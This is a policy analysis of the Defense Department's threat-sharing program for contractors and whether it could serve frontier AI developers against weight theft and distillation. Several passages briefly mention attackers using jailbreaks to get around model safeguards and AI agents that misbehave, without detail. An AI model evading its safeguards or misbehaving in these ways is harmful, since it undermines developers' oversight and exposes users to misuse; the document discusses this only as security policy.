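The vulnerability program has more informative results. In its 2021–2022 pilot, 288 researchers examined 368 systems at 41 companies and filed 1,019 reports, according to Kalka. Of these, 403 were actionable, about ten per company, and all 403 were closed. This is fairly good evidence that small contractors had flaws they had not found or fixed themselves.

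For 2025, DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026) lists 231 reported flaws, 128 successful repairs and 29 unsuccessful attempts. However, DC3's annual report for the same year appears to show 128 actionable reports but only 39 repairs. The two documents may count repairs differently.

DC3 has also estimated how much money these repairs saved:

| Where the estimate appears | Flaws | Claimed saving | Saving per flaw |
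|---|---|---|---|
| Kalka's 2024 slides, on the pilot | 403 | $1.8 billion | $4.5 million |
| Kalka's 2025 slides | 103 | $503 million | $4.88 million |
| Kalka's 2026 slides | 128 | $1.3 billion | $10.22 million |
| DC3's 2026 fact sheet | 128 | $2 million to $97.7 million | $16,000 to $763,000 |

The savings estimates in the slides are not credible because they count every repaired flaw as a separate data breach prevented. In 2025 and 2026 Kalka multiplied the number of repaired flaws by IBM's figure for the average cost of a breach, and the pilot's total is consistent with the same method. The estimated saving per flaw more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, probably because Kalka switched from IBM's worldwide average to its higher US average.

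The last two rows cover the same 128 repairs, but the estimate in the slides is more than 13 times the fact sheet's highest estimate. Even the fact sheet assumes that hackers would have exploited every flaw once a year.

DC3 also wrote in its 2024 annual report that the vulnerability program had saved about $475 billion. This is probably a misprint for $475 million, since that would be $4 million to $5 million for each of the roughly 100 flaws that companies had fixed by then.

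### What members say

Members have given few public accounts of the program. Kalka quoted two anonymous ones in his 2024 slides, both about adversary emulation tests. One company said the test had revealed "blind spots that our previous $40,000 pen test did not reveal." The other said its outside IT provider had felt pressure to do well, and so had finally made the corrections the company had been asking for.

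DCISE's director chose these quotes, so they are probably among the most favorable. Still, the second describes the provider fixing the problems before the test began, a benefit that is easy to overlook. Neither company mentions threat indicators or classified information.

Few members are likely to have had this experience. DC3 carried out 12 of its related resilience assessments in 2024, which would be about one for every hundred members. Each assessment is a review of a company's security practices, based on a 299-item questionnaire.

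Kalka told Host that DCISE's services had detected and stopped malicious activity on company networks, and that anonymous sharing had built trust. Both claims are plausible, but he gave no cases or survey results.

### RAND's study of small contractors

The most detailed outside analysis comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that runs research centers for the Defense Department. Gonzales, Harting and colleagues (2020), in *Unclassified and Secure*, asked whether contractors could afford the security that the department required of them. They had no budgets from a representative group of contractors, so they made estimates from general industry figures:

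1. A contractor spends about 4.7% of its revenue on information technology (IT). This is near the top of the usual range for high-tech companies.
2. A typical company spends about 6% of its IT budget on security.
3. A contractor should spend 14% to 22%. IBM recommended 14% for companies with serious security concerns, and data from the research firm Forrester suggested 30% or more for companies that had been hacked. The average of 14% and 30% is 22%.
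4. A security specialist costs about $131,000 a year, and a company with revenue of $10 million to $20 million needs at least one.

If Pinecrest had revenue of $10 million, its IT budget would be $470,000. It would typically spend $28,200 of that on security, and only $103,400 even if it followed the higher recommendation. It could not afford one specialist, let alone the software the specialist would need.

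(The cost of a specialist should be higher. Gonzales and colleagues cite benefits as 33.6% of total compensation, but they added 33.6% to the salary instead. The correct figure is about $148,000, which strengthens their argument.)

They concluded that most small contractors and some medium-sized ones probably could not afford the required protections. They defined small broadly, as any company with revenue below $100 million, which covers all but a few hundred of the roughly 72,000 contractors in their estimate.

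They also discussed security with four anonymous contractors through a third party, and acknowledged that this was "not a scientific survey." Three of the four were medium-sized. The fourth, with revenue of $81 million to $100 million, was near the top of the small category. It employed nine security specialists and considered its budget adequate, although it wanted more staff. The study therefore contains no direct evidence from a company like Pinecrest. Its conclusion about small contractors depends on the industry figures, and its recommended spending levels are partly a matter of opinion.

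Gonzales and colleagues called the existing program "more exclusive than inclusive" because many small contractors lacked the government access card or digital certificate needed to use its portal. The 2024 rule later dropped the clearance requirement, but members still need a certificate.

### The program RAND proposed

Gonzales and colleagues proposed a new voluntary program that would provide security tools as well as information. The department would buy the tools in bulk and give them to smaller contractors free or at a discount. In return, contractors would send technical data from the tools to a security operations center after software had removed personal and commercial details. Analysts there would watch for attacks on many companies at once and tell each one how to respond.

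The study offers two versions. In the first, the department would run the center and connect it directly to contractors' networks. In the second, private security firms would deal with the contractors and pass combined data to the department. The second might worry contractors less but would probably cost more because it needs more centers. In either version, contractors could move their sensitive data into a protected commercial cloud, which the researchers thought might be the most cost-effective option.

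The tools a contractor received would depend on the data it held. Contractors with unique military technology would get the most, and those with no sensitive defense data would get none.

The researchers did not estimate the total cost, which is a serious gap. If a tenth of the small contractors each received tools worth $50,000 a year, the tools alone would cost about $360 million a year. (The $50,000 is an invented figure.)

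DCISE Cubed now carries out part of the earlier proposal by giving contractors free monitoring in exchange for anonymized data. But it monitors only 350 firewalls, and there are 72,000 contractors.

### Do small companies benefit most?

One reply to RAND's criticism is that small contractors have the most to gain from joining because they cannot afford good security. The Carnegie Mellon researchers thought much the same about the 2011 pilot. The program has also become less exclusive. The DoD Cyber Crime Center says the program's recent growth has been mainly among small and medium-sized companies.

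This reply is convincing for the services but much less so for the threat reports. Pinecrest can use a domain-name filter without hiring anyone, but a report on a hacking group's methods is of little use if nobody there has time to read it. Even the services leave some work to the company. In the vulnerability program, 29 of 157 attempted repairs (18%) failed in 2025.

Large contractors may also gain when small ones join, because they may lose less data if their suppliers are better protected.

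### Thefts since the program began

Hackers have continued to steal from defense contractors. Gonzales and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal article from 2018, ten years after DCISE began operations, about Chinese hackers who breached Navy contractors. Investigations after major attacks found that subcontractors across the military lagged in security and "frequently suffered breaches."

These thefts show that the program did not solve the problem, but they are weak evidence about whether it helps. The study does not report whether the breached companies were members. If they were not, the thefts are a reason to widen the program. Otherwise, it would matter whether DCISE had warned them and whether they acted on the warning.

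Thefts are also much easier to learn about than attacks that a warning stopped. A company that blocks a malicious domain may never find out what the hackers wanted. Even a large fall in thefts might have a cause other than the program, such as better commercial software or hackers turning to other targets.

### How to measure whether it works

The Department of Defense said in its 2024 strategy that it would seek to measure how effective its contractor security programs and services were. The strategy runs through fiscal 2027, and the department does not appear to have published results yet.

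The best test of the services would be a randomized trial. DC3 could recruit companies that want help and assign them at random to three groups:

- The first group would wait a year before receiving a service.
- The second would get a filter that uses only commercial threat data.
- The third would get the same filter with the government's non-public data added.

Comparing the first two groups would show how much an ordinary filter helps, and comparing the last two would show how much the government's information adds. Waiting would be easier to justify if DC3 could not serve everyone at once anyway.

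An independent team would have to look for break-ins in the same way at every company. It could not rely on companies' own reports, because a company with better monitoring finds more break-ins and could appear less secure. The team should also record what the hackers reached.

The main difficulty is enrolling enough companies. Suppose hackers break into 10% of unprotected companies in a year, and the commercial filter cuts this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 430 companies in each of three groups, or 1,300 in total, which is the program's entire current membership. If adding the government's data reduced break-ins only from 5% to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 companies per group to detect the difference.

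A cheaper method could measure the government's contribution. Each filter would check every connection against both the commercial list and the government's, and record those that only the government's list flagged. Investigators would then examine a sample of the computers involved for signs of hacking. Because each company would serve as its own comparison, a few hundred companies might be enough. This method would show how often the government's data caught something a commercial product would have missed, but not how much damage the data had prevented.

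DC3 could also test the 95% claim by drawing a random sample of its indicators and checking when each first appeared on several named commercial lists. This would take far less work than a trial, and DC3 could publish the totals without revealing any indicators.

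## How threat information reaches frontier AI developers now

In June 2026 President Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence and technical support like that given to defense contractors. It is unclear how much progress the agencies have made. The newer arrangements with the most public detail mostly deal with other matters, such as flaws in widely used software and the hacking abilities of new models.

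### Warnings about thieves and warnings about models

Suppose the government warns Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier AI developer, that a foreign hacking group has registered a domain name imitating the login page of Larkfield's cloud provider and plans to email the engineers who can reach the model weights. Larkfield can block the domain, search its traffic records and watch those engineers' accounts. DCISE sends this sort of information to defense contractors.

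Suppose government testers tell Larkfield that its next model can break into well-defended company networks without human help. Larkfield might delay the release or restrict who can use the model. The finding also means a theft of the weights would do more damage, but Larkfield would learn nothing from it about who might try to steal them or how.

Some information falls between these two cases. To stop others from copying its model through the model's answers, which is called distillation, Larkfield would need to know which ordinary-looking accounts are suspicious. A report of a software flaw helps Larkfield if it runs that software, whoever the attacker is.

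### Can AI developers join the defense program?

An AI developer can join the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program if it is a defense contractor and owns or operates an unclassified system that handles covered defense information. Several developers are defense contractors. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

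The second condition is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on what data the company receives and where it does the work. Larkfield might have any of these contracts:

- Larkfield sells office staff at the Pentagon access to its ordinary chatbot, and the department forbids them to enter sensitive material. Larkfield holds no covered defense information, so it cannot join.
- The department gives Larkfield export-controlled maintenance manuals for a fighter aircraft, and Larkfield trains a version of its model on them on its own unclassified servers. It can join.
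- Larkfield installs its model on a classified network that the government runs. Its engineers there need clearances, and Larkfield needs a facility clearance. It still cannot join if no covered defense information reaches its own unclassified systems.

In the second case, the new weights might be covered defense information. The Department of Defense counts information a contractor develops while carrying out an agreement as covered, and its examples of technical information include data sets and source code. If the government restricted the release of the fighter-maintenance model, Larkfield could probably use the program's threat indicators on the servers that held it. The weights of its general commercial model would probably not qualify, because Larkfield developed them for its own business.

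A developer that keeps all its defense data with a cloud provider might have to ask the department whether it qualifies for membership. The rule's definition of a covered system includes one that another company operates for the contractor, but a member must "own or operate" such a system itself.

Whether a developer has a facility clearance is also hard to infer. A developer that works on classified networks probably has one or relies on a cleared partner, because such work generally requires a clearance. Hiring people who had clearances in the military is not enough, because the company itself must be cleared.

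It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer belongs to the program, because a company can be a member without announcing it. The most likely members are large technology companies that also sell cloud computing to the department, since they handle more military data than a company that sells only a model.

### What a dispute could change

A developer's standing with the department can change quickly. In early 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Part 236 does not list such a designation as a reason to exclude a company, but the department can end any member's participation at any time.

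Trump's June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), puts contracts at risk more generally. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One policy is that companies must not be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

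Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the permitted reasons. An agency could therefore keep a contract with a developer to continue exchanging intelligence. Without an exception, a developer in a dispute over how the military uses its model could also lose its place in the program, because a company that stops being a defense contractor no longer qualifies.

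### Other channels

The table lists the main channels outside the program. All of them are voluntary for the companies.

| Channel | Who takes part | What passes | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI security center | The NSA and selected companies | Intelligence about state hackers, to companies | Unclear |
| Partnerships under the June memorandum | Defense, energy and intelligence agencies, and willing companies | Possibly threat intelligence and technical support, to companies | Not stated |
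| Distillation warnings | The White House, NSA, FBI, CISA and AI companies | Copiers' identities and methods, to companies | The September 2026 advisory is public |
| Model testing | The NSA, other agencies and AI developers | Access to models, to the government; assessments, to developers | The tests are |
| Gold Eagle | Three agencies, AI developers and essential services | Software flaws and fixes, in both directions | Not stated |
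| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers and other industry partners | Shared analysis of threats, between companies | Probably not |
| SAFE (proposed) | Technology companies and other organizations | Reports of AI failures, between companies | Probably not |

### The NSA's work with AI companies

The NSA has the most direct responsibility for warning AI developers about foreign spies. It announced its AI Security Center in 2023, after a study highlighted the need to protect AI models from theft and sabotage, SecurityWeek reported.

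A year later, Ms. Walter, the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that she wanted only a few partnerships with the big AI developers, although more than 1,000 companies already worked with her center. She said the NSA would share "what we know about nation-state actors targeting AI or trying to use it" for malicious purposes, and planned to publish joint advisories with the developers.

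This is good evidence that the NSA meant to warn developers about the hackers who targeted them, but weaker evidence that developers now receive such warnings regularly, because Walter was describing a new effort and did not say how many companies or reports it involved.

The center has since changed its name. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's mission as promoting the secure development and use of advanced AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. A commercial model that the military doesn't use may be outside that mission. But the NSA also promises to work with industry, guided by intelligence, to defend the nation's AI, and it includes protecting models and training data from theft in AI security.

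The NSA also offers free services to any company that has a contract with the department or access to its non-public information. These services are easier to qualify for than the defense program. Larkfield could sign up for the NSA's filter for malicious domains even if it sold the department only an ordinary chatbot.

### The order to form partnerships

Trump's June memorandum gave the agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies." He signed it on June 5, so the deadline was October 3. The signing was on a Friday in the same week as an executive order on AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

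The work falls to the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director, who acts through the agency's AI center. GovExec (2026) reported that the aim was to prevent adversaries from stealing, copying or compromising advanced models. The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses
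- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and digital security at data centers
- technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners"

The last item is the clearest official use of the defense industrial base as a model for AI developers. But Trump applies the comparison to technical support and lists threat intelligence separately. He does not name the voluntary program or say companies should sign anything like its Framework Agreement. The support he means could be closer to the NSA's filters and scans than to DCISE's threat reports.

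The memorandum does not require a defense contract, so it could apply to developers who are ineligible for the program. The help with vetting also covers a risk that threat indicators do not, because a spy who gets a job at Larkfield with permission to copy the weights may never need to use a malicious domain.

Every item on the list is optional, though, and the memorandum sets no minimum number of partners and no deadline for passing on a warning. The agencies might satisfy it with a few briefings instead of a daily supply of indicators. The work also depends on money from Congress.

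### Warnings about copied models

Officials have said more in public about distillation than about stolen weights. In a memo on April 23, 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The memo named no companies. In a separate post, he said the copiers used jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards, and tens of thousands of proxies, which hide a user's location, Defense One (2026) reported.

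The memo promised American AI companies information about these attempts, including "the tactics employed and actors involved," as Just Security quotes it. DCISE offers defense contractors similar information. If the government told Larkfield which proxy services a copier used, Larkfield could look for groups of accounts that connected through them.

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a public advisory about distillation campaigns by AI companies based in China. A public advisory can reach every developer, including those without government contracts or security clearances. The companies it describes can read it too, so the agencies may have shared more in private.

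Just Security also describes a bill, DAAMTA, that would create a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report to the government. Such reports could be especially useful for detecting distillation, because a developer can see suspicious queries to its own model that an intelligence agency might miss.

### Classified tests and the unpublished framework

The government also wants information about the models themselves. Trump's executive order of June 2, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

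1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as essential services can strengthen their defenses early.

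The order rules out using this process as a mandatory license. Access must come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. These protections matter for security because a developer that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model also gives thieves another place to attack.

In return, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate." Larkfield would learn what the government thinks its model can do, which would help it choose safeguards, but the order does not require agencies to share intelligence about people trying to steal the weights. If an assessment is classified, agencies might give uncleared staff an unclassified summary.

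Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House invited AI developers to review the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

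The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the two sides exchange anything beyond test results. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the August talks as work on secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Companies were suggesting ways to keep federal contracts. The talks could have covered theft as well as model capabilities, but the order behind the framework concerns capabilities.

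The order asks developers to give access only to models that pass the threshold, but the NSA may want access to more. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported this in late August.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes the process because the NSA director helps set the threshold and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standards, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu also wants public criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, which Liu considers manageable.

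On September 29, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord may have changed some earlier arrangements.

### Gold Eagle

The June executive order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle. AI models have become good at finding them, so several companies may find the same flaw at about the same time, and the software's maintainers may receive more reports than they can handle. Gold Eagle is meant to check the reports, decide which flaws are most urgent and coordinate the fixes.

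The Treasury Department, CISA and the Defense Department manage the US AI and cybersecurity coordination group, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), on the law firm Wiley's website. Claims Journal reported that the group would bring AI developers together with providers of essential services (*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). SC Media also expected Anthropic to take part. Anthropic had promised to show federal officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, so in this case a developer would be warning the government.

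Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in software that manages large groups of servers. If Larkfield uses that software to store its weights, a quick fix protects it from any hacker who might exploit the flaw. But Larkfield would not learn that a particular group was trying to break in, or had already broken in the week before.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not made clear at the launch how companies would join, what rules would govern sharing or how the government would protect reports of unrepaired flaws. The last question matters most, because a list of serious, unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to hackers.

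### Exchanges between companies

AI developers also share information with each other without the government. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was working with other developers on a common understanding of threats through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI companies support. OpenAI was concerned that criminals or spies might use any company's advanced model for cyberattacks. The work is mainly about misuse of models, but companies that meet to discuss misuse could also share information about who is attacking them.

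A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), concerns AI systems that misbehave. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations published the plan on August 4. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, analyze them together and warn any affected organization. No single company would control the findings.

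The alliance was still asking for ideas on how SAFE should work. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told Muncaster that existing systems for reporting software flaws do not suit AI agents, because an agent's failure often has "no signature to match and no fix to deploy." He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, since companies rarely publish them.

SAFE shares some features with the defense program, such as confidential reports and joint analysis, but its reports would mostly describe what an AI system did wrong. If a foreign spy stole Larkfield's weights through an infected laptop, SAFE might not treat the theft as an AI incident.

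### Proposals for a new channel

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) called for an AI threat fusion center, which would bring together information that government and companies hold separately. Hersman wrote it after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12. Anthropic disputed the government's reason, which it described as a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on June 30 after the two reached an agreement.

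Hersman argues that both sides had to invent the rules during the crisis because they lacked shared facts and a standard process. She thinks the episode left trust low and that the solution is closer contact between the government and developers.

Hersman is most worried about biology. In a 2025 test, AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though the test measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Companies and governments already have ways to share unclassified information about cyberattacks, but Hersman says nothing similar exists for biological threats. The government's information about people seeking dangerous capabilities is highly classified.

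Her proposal therefore needs intelligence about people, as the defense program does, but for a different purpose. If a report told Larkfield how a hostile state was trying to get help with a pathogen, the company could look for that pattern in users' questions. The same report would not necessarily help it stop that state's hackers from stealing its model weights.

Hersman also cites three research organizations with related ideas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information about AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national security intelligence with frontier developers, and the Center for a New American Security recommends that the government share more information with the AI industry.

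Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company wanted to "plug into the structures that government already uses." In its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued that advanced hacking abilities would soon spread beyond a few American companies as competitors adapted and techniques became known. The plan calls for government and industry to exchange threat intelligence faster, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

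That could get sharing started sooner than setting up a new center would. It would also keep any limits of the existing channels, such as the defense program's requirement that participants hold military data. In a separate call for collective defense, OpenAI asked security companies to share threat intelligence and to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether the fixes work.

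Two other proposals focus on theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the greatest danger is the theft of unreleased models that companies use internally. A rival that stole one could gain abilities it could not yet get by querying a public model.

Congress Docket's *H.R. 3919* describes a House bill that would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. The playbook would cover systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security, including private ones, so a developer could benefit without a defense contract. It could help Larkfield decide how to store its weights and who should have access. Larkfield would still need another channel to learn that a particular group was about to attack.

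## Which features of the program would work for AI developers

An arrangement for AI developers could copy much of the program, including its standard agreement, its tiers of access and its method of separating usable facts from secret ones. It would need a different membership rule, because the current one depends on military data. Anonymous reporting would work poorly among a handful of competitors. Something outside the arrangement would also have to set a required level of security, as contract clauses and a public standard do in defense. The government has struggled to check whether defense contractors comply.

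### How close the analogy is

| Feature | Defense program | Frontier AI developers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 1,300 members | A handful | No, but a small group is mostly easier |
| What needs protection | Defense data on thousands of networks | Model weights on far fewer systems | Partly |
| Attackers | Foreign intelligence services and criminals | Probably the same services, plus companies that copy models | Mostly |
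| Legal basis for membership | A defense contract and covered defense information | Often neither | No |
| Staff who could get clearances | Many at cleared contractors | Unknown, and probably fewer | Poorly |
| Security skill | From very poor to excellent | Probably high, with weaker suppliers | Only for the largest contractors |
| What companies can report | Malicious files, domains and break-ins | The same, plus suspicious queries to their models | Yes |

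The biggest difference between defense contractors and AI developers is how many there are. The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and DCISE reaches its members mostly through written products and data feeds. If a program covered five AI developers, the government could assign an analyst to each. The 2008 version of the defense program is a better precedent than today's, because it had 16 companies and officials could brief the chief executives in person.

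AI developers also differ from defense contractors in what they have to protect. A foreign service that steals model weights can run the model as soon as it has enough computers, whereas one that steals fighter designs still has to build the aircraft, or a weapon against it. Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, would therefore gain less from learning about a theft afterwards than Aldergate Avionics, the hypothetical radar company. But Larkfield can keep its weights on a limited number of servers, while a weapon's designs may be on the networks of hundreds of suppliers. Stolen weights also lose value fairly quickly, since developers keep releasing stronger models.

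### What a new arrangement could copy

The standard agreement would be the easiest part to copy. The department and its first contractors needed a year to work out how to share information in confidence, and AI developers could skip most of that work. Since every developer would sign the same agreement, none would need to worry that a competitor had better terms. The program lets members share threat information with their outside security providers, with permission, and AI developers could do the same with the cloud companies that host their model weights.

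The limits on how the government can use reported information would have to be stricter for AI developers. The current rule lets the government share identifying information for national security in general, and after the dispute over Anthropic's models, a developer might fear that officials would use its breach reports against it.

Tiered access should also work. A few cleared people at each developer could read about the attackers, while everyone else got unclassified indicators. One commenter on the 2024 rule suggested that each item sent to uncleared companies include an "impact statement" explaining why the government was sending it. The department answered by pointing to its existing privacy and classification documents. Impact statements would suit AI developers well, because a skilled engineer who knows why a domain matters can look for related ones.

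Anonymized reporting would be harder to copy in a small group of AI developers. If DCISE warns its members that hackers have broken into an unnamed company, each member knows only that the victim is one of about 1,300 others. In a group of five developers, the victim would be one of four, and a detail such as the type of chip or the cloud provider could identify it.

The government could make victims harder to identify by describing only the attackers' method, letting the victim approve the text, and including cloud and chip companies in the group. But these steps take time and remove details that defenders could use. The five developers might do better to accept that they will recognize each other and sign an agreement not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. The agreement would protect a victim from its competitors' sales teams, but the victim would have to trust its competitors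 to comply.

### Objections to the analogy

Larkfield may not have the defense contract and military data that the program requires for membership. But a new arrangement could have a different legal basis, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum already allows partnerships without a defense contract. A draft of the 2026 defense policy act included a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

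This reply is convincing for the information the government sends out. It is less convincing for the information companies send back, because the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours comes from defense contracts. Without a contract or a new law, Larkfield could choose not to report a break-in.

Slow clearances are a smaller problem than they seem because only a few people at each developer would need a background investigation, which can take months. If five developers each had ten people cleared, the total would be 50, or about 7% of the 742 clearances that Homeland Security authorized for private-sector partners in 2021 and 2022.

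Clearing the companies themselves could be harder, because the government examines foreign ownership before it grants a facility clearance and AI developers may have foreign investors. Developers could avoid much of this review if their cleared staff read classified material only at government sites, although staff who have to travel will read less of it.

Foreign staff are a more serious difficulty. The program limits even its unclassified threat information to US citizens unless the government makes an exception. Suppose more than a third of Larkfield's security engineers are foreign citizens. If one of them is on duty when a warning arrives at night, that engineer is not allowed to open it without an exception.

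For unclassified warnings, the government could drop the citizenship rule and let each developer decide who needs the information. Some indicators would probably leak, but the government has already judged them safe to release without classification. Classified briefings have no such simple fix. If Larkfield's head of security is a foreign citizen, that person will have to approve expensive changes on a subordinate's word.

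The last objection is that network indicators would probably miss a theft by an insider.

Supporters could reply that intelligence agencies sometimes learn about insiders in other ways, for example by intercepting a recruiter's messages. The agencies could also tell developers how foreign services approach employees, and the June memorandum offers help with vetting. But the agencies will not know about every recruit, and even when they do, Larkfield cannot easily dismiss someone over an accusation it is not allowed to repeat. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights would protect Larkfield better, and it can adopt one without any intelligence. The objection is therefore strong against a program that sends only indicators, and weaker against one that also gives briefings.

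### Indicators or briefings

Skilled companies probably gain less from indicators than from briefings on what attackers want and how they work. Contractors in the 2011 pilot already knew most of the NSA's signatures, which suggests that indicators add little for such companies. A developer with a good security team can also buy commercial lists of malicious domains and catch some attacks that match no list.

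Larkfield has a harder time finding out what a foreign service is trying to steal, which a list of 1,000 domains would not show. Suppose its security team has been concentrating on the servers that hold finished weights, then learns from a briefing that the service is more interested in Larkfield's training code, which hundreds of employees can copy to their laptops. Larkfield could then move people and money to protecting the code.

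There are also good arguments for sharing indicators. A technician can test an indicator in minutes by searching old traffic records, while a briefing may be too vague to act on. A skilled company may also learn more from each new indicator, because it keeps better records and knows what else to look for. Larkfield's suppliers, such as a small firm that maintains its data center's cooling system, may have weak security and need indicators for the same reasons as a foundry.

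A sensible program would send indicators automatically to AI developers and their suppliers, and use officials' time for briefings. The evidence for this approach is thin because no public study compares indicators with briefings. The pilot tested signatures but did not measure what briefings added.

### Who sets the security standard in defense

The program is voluntary and does not require its members to meet a security standard. The Department of Defense describes it as a complement to the duties in the department's contracts. When a commenter asked whether a company's access to the program's resources could depend on its certification level or security score, the department replied that the program did not have this information.

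The requirements work as follows:

1. The department puts a clause in the contract. *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) defines "adequate security" as protection commensurate with the probability and consequences of loss or misuse.
2. The clause points to a public standard, Special Publication 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has 110 requirements, on matters such as staff training and two-factor login.
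3. The company scores itself and enters the result in a department database. Scores run from −203 to 110.
4. If the company knowingly misstates its security, the Justice Department can pursue it under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* describes this as a continuing risk for contractors.

For example, LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to apply the standard, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026). Government assessors had given the company a score of −170.

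The Defense Department began sharing information with contractors years before the government set specific security requirements for them. According to GAO, the department started working with selected companies in 2007, and the government issued no specific requirements until 2016. The NSA's free services can now help a company meet some of those requirements, including those on risk assessment, which gives contractors that have to comply another reason to accept help.

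### The certification scheme and its suspension

For years the government mostly trusted contractors' own reports, and the results were poor. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that in 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found that all ten had violated the NIST standard. The ten were not necessarily typical, but this is a bad result for requirements that had been in force for about five years.

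The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance, and simplified it in 2024. It has three levels:

| Level | Data the company handles | Requirements | Who checks, as planned | Who checks during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not public | 15 | The company, every year | The company |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | For defense-related data, an accredited outside assessor every three years | The company |
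| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | No Level 3 check required |

The government also still makes some spot checks of its own.

In March 2026, GAO found that the department's plans for the scheme covered six of the seven elements of a good strategy. The department had only partly dealt with the seventh, outside factors that could make the scheme fail. One factor was a shortage of assessors, and another was that small companies might leave defense work because of the cost. As of December 2025, the scheme had 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors.

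Officials told GAO that they could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not produce more assessors and that frequent waivers could defeat the scheme's purpose. The department agreed to assess these factors and plan for them.

Secureframe reports that by the end of March there were 103 assessment organizations, and 1,074 companies held a Level 2 certificate. If half of the 80,000 contractors that may hold covered defense information needed an outside assessment every three years, each organization would have to complete about 130 a year.

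On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have made outside assessments common from November 10. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens," according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, according to the department's *About CMMC*.

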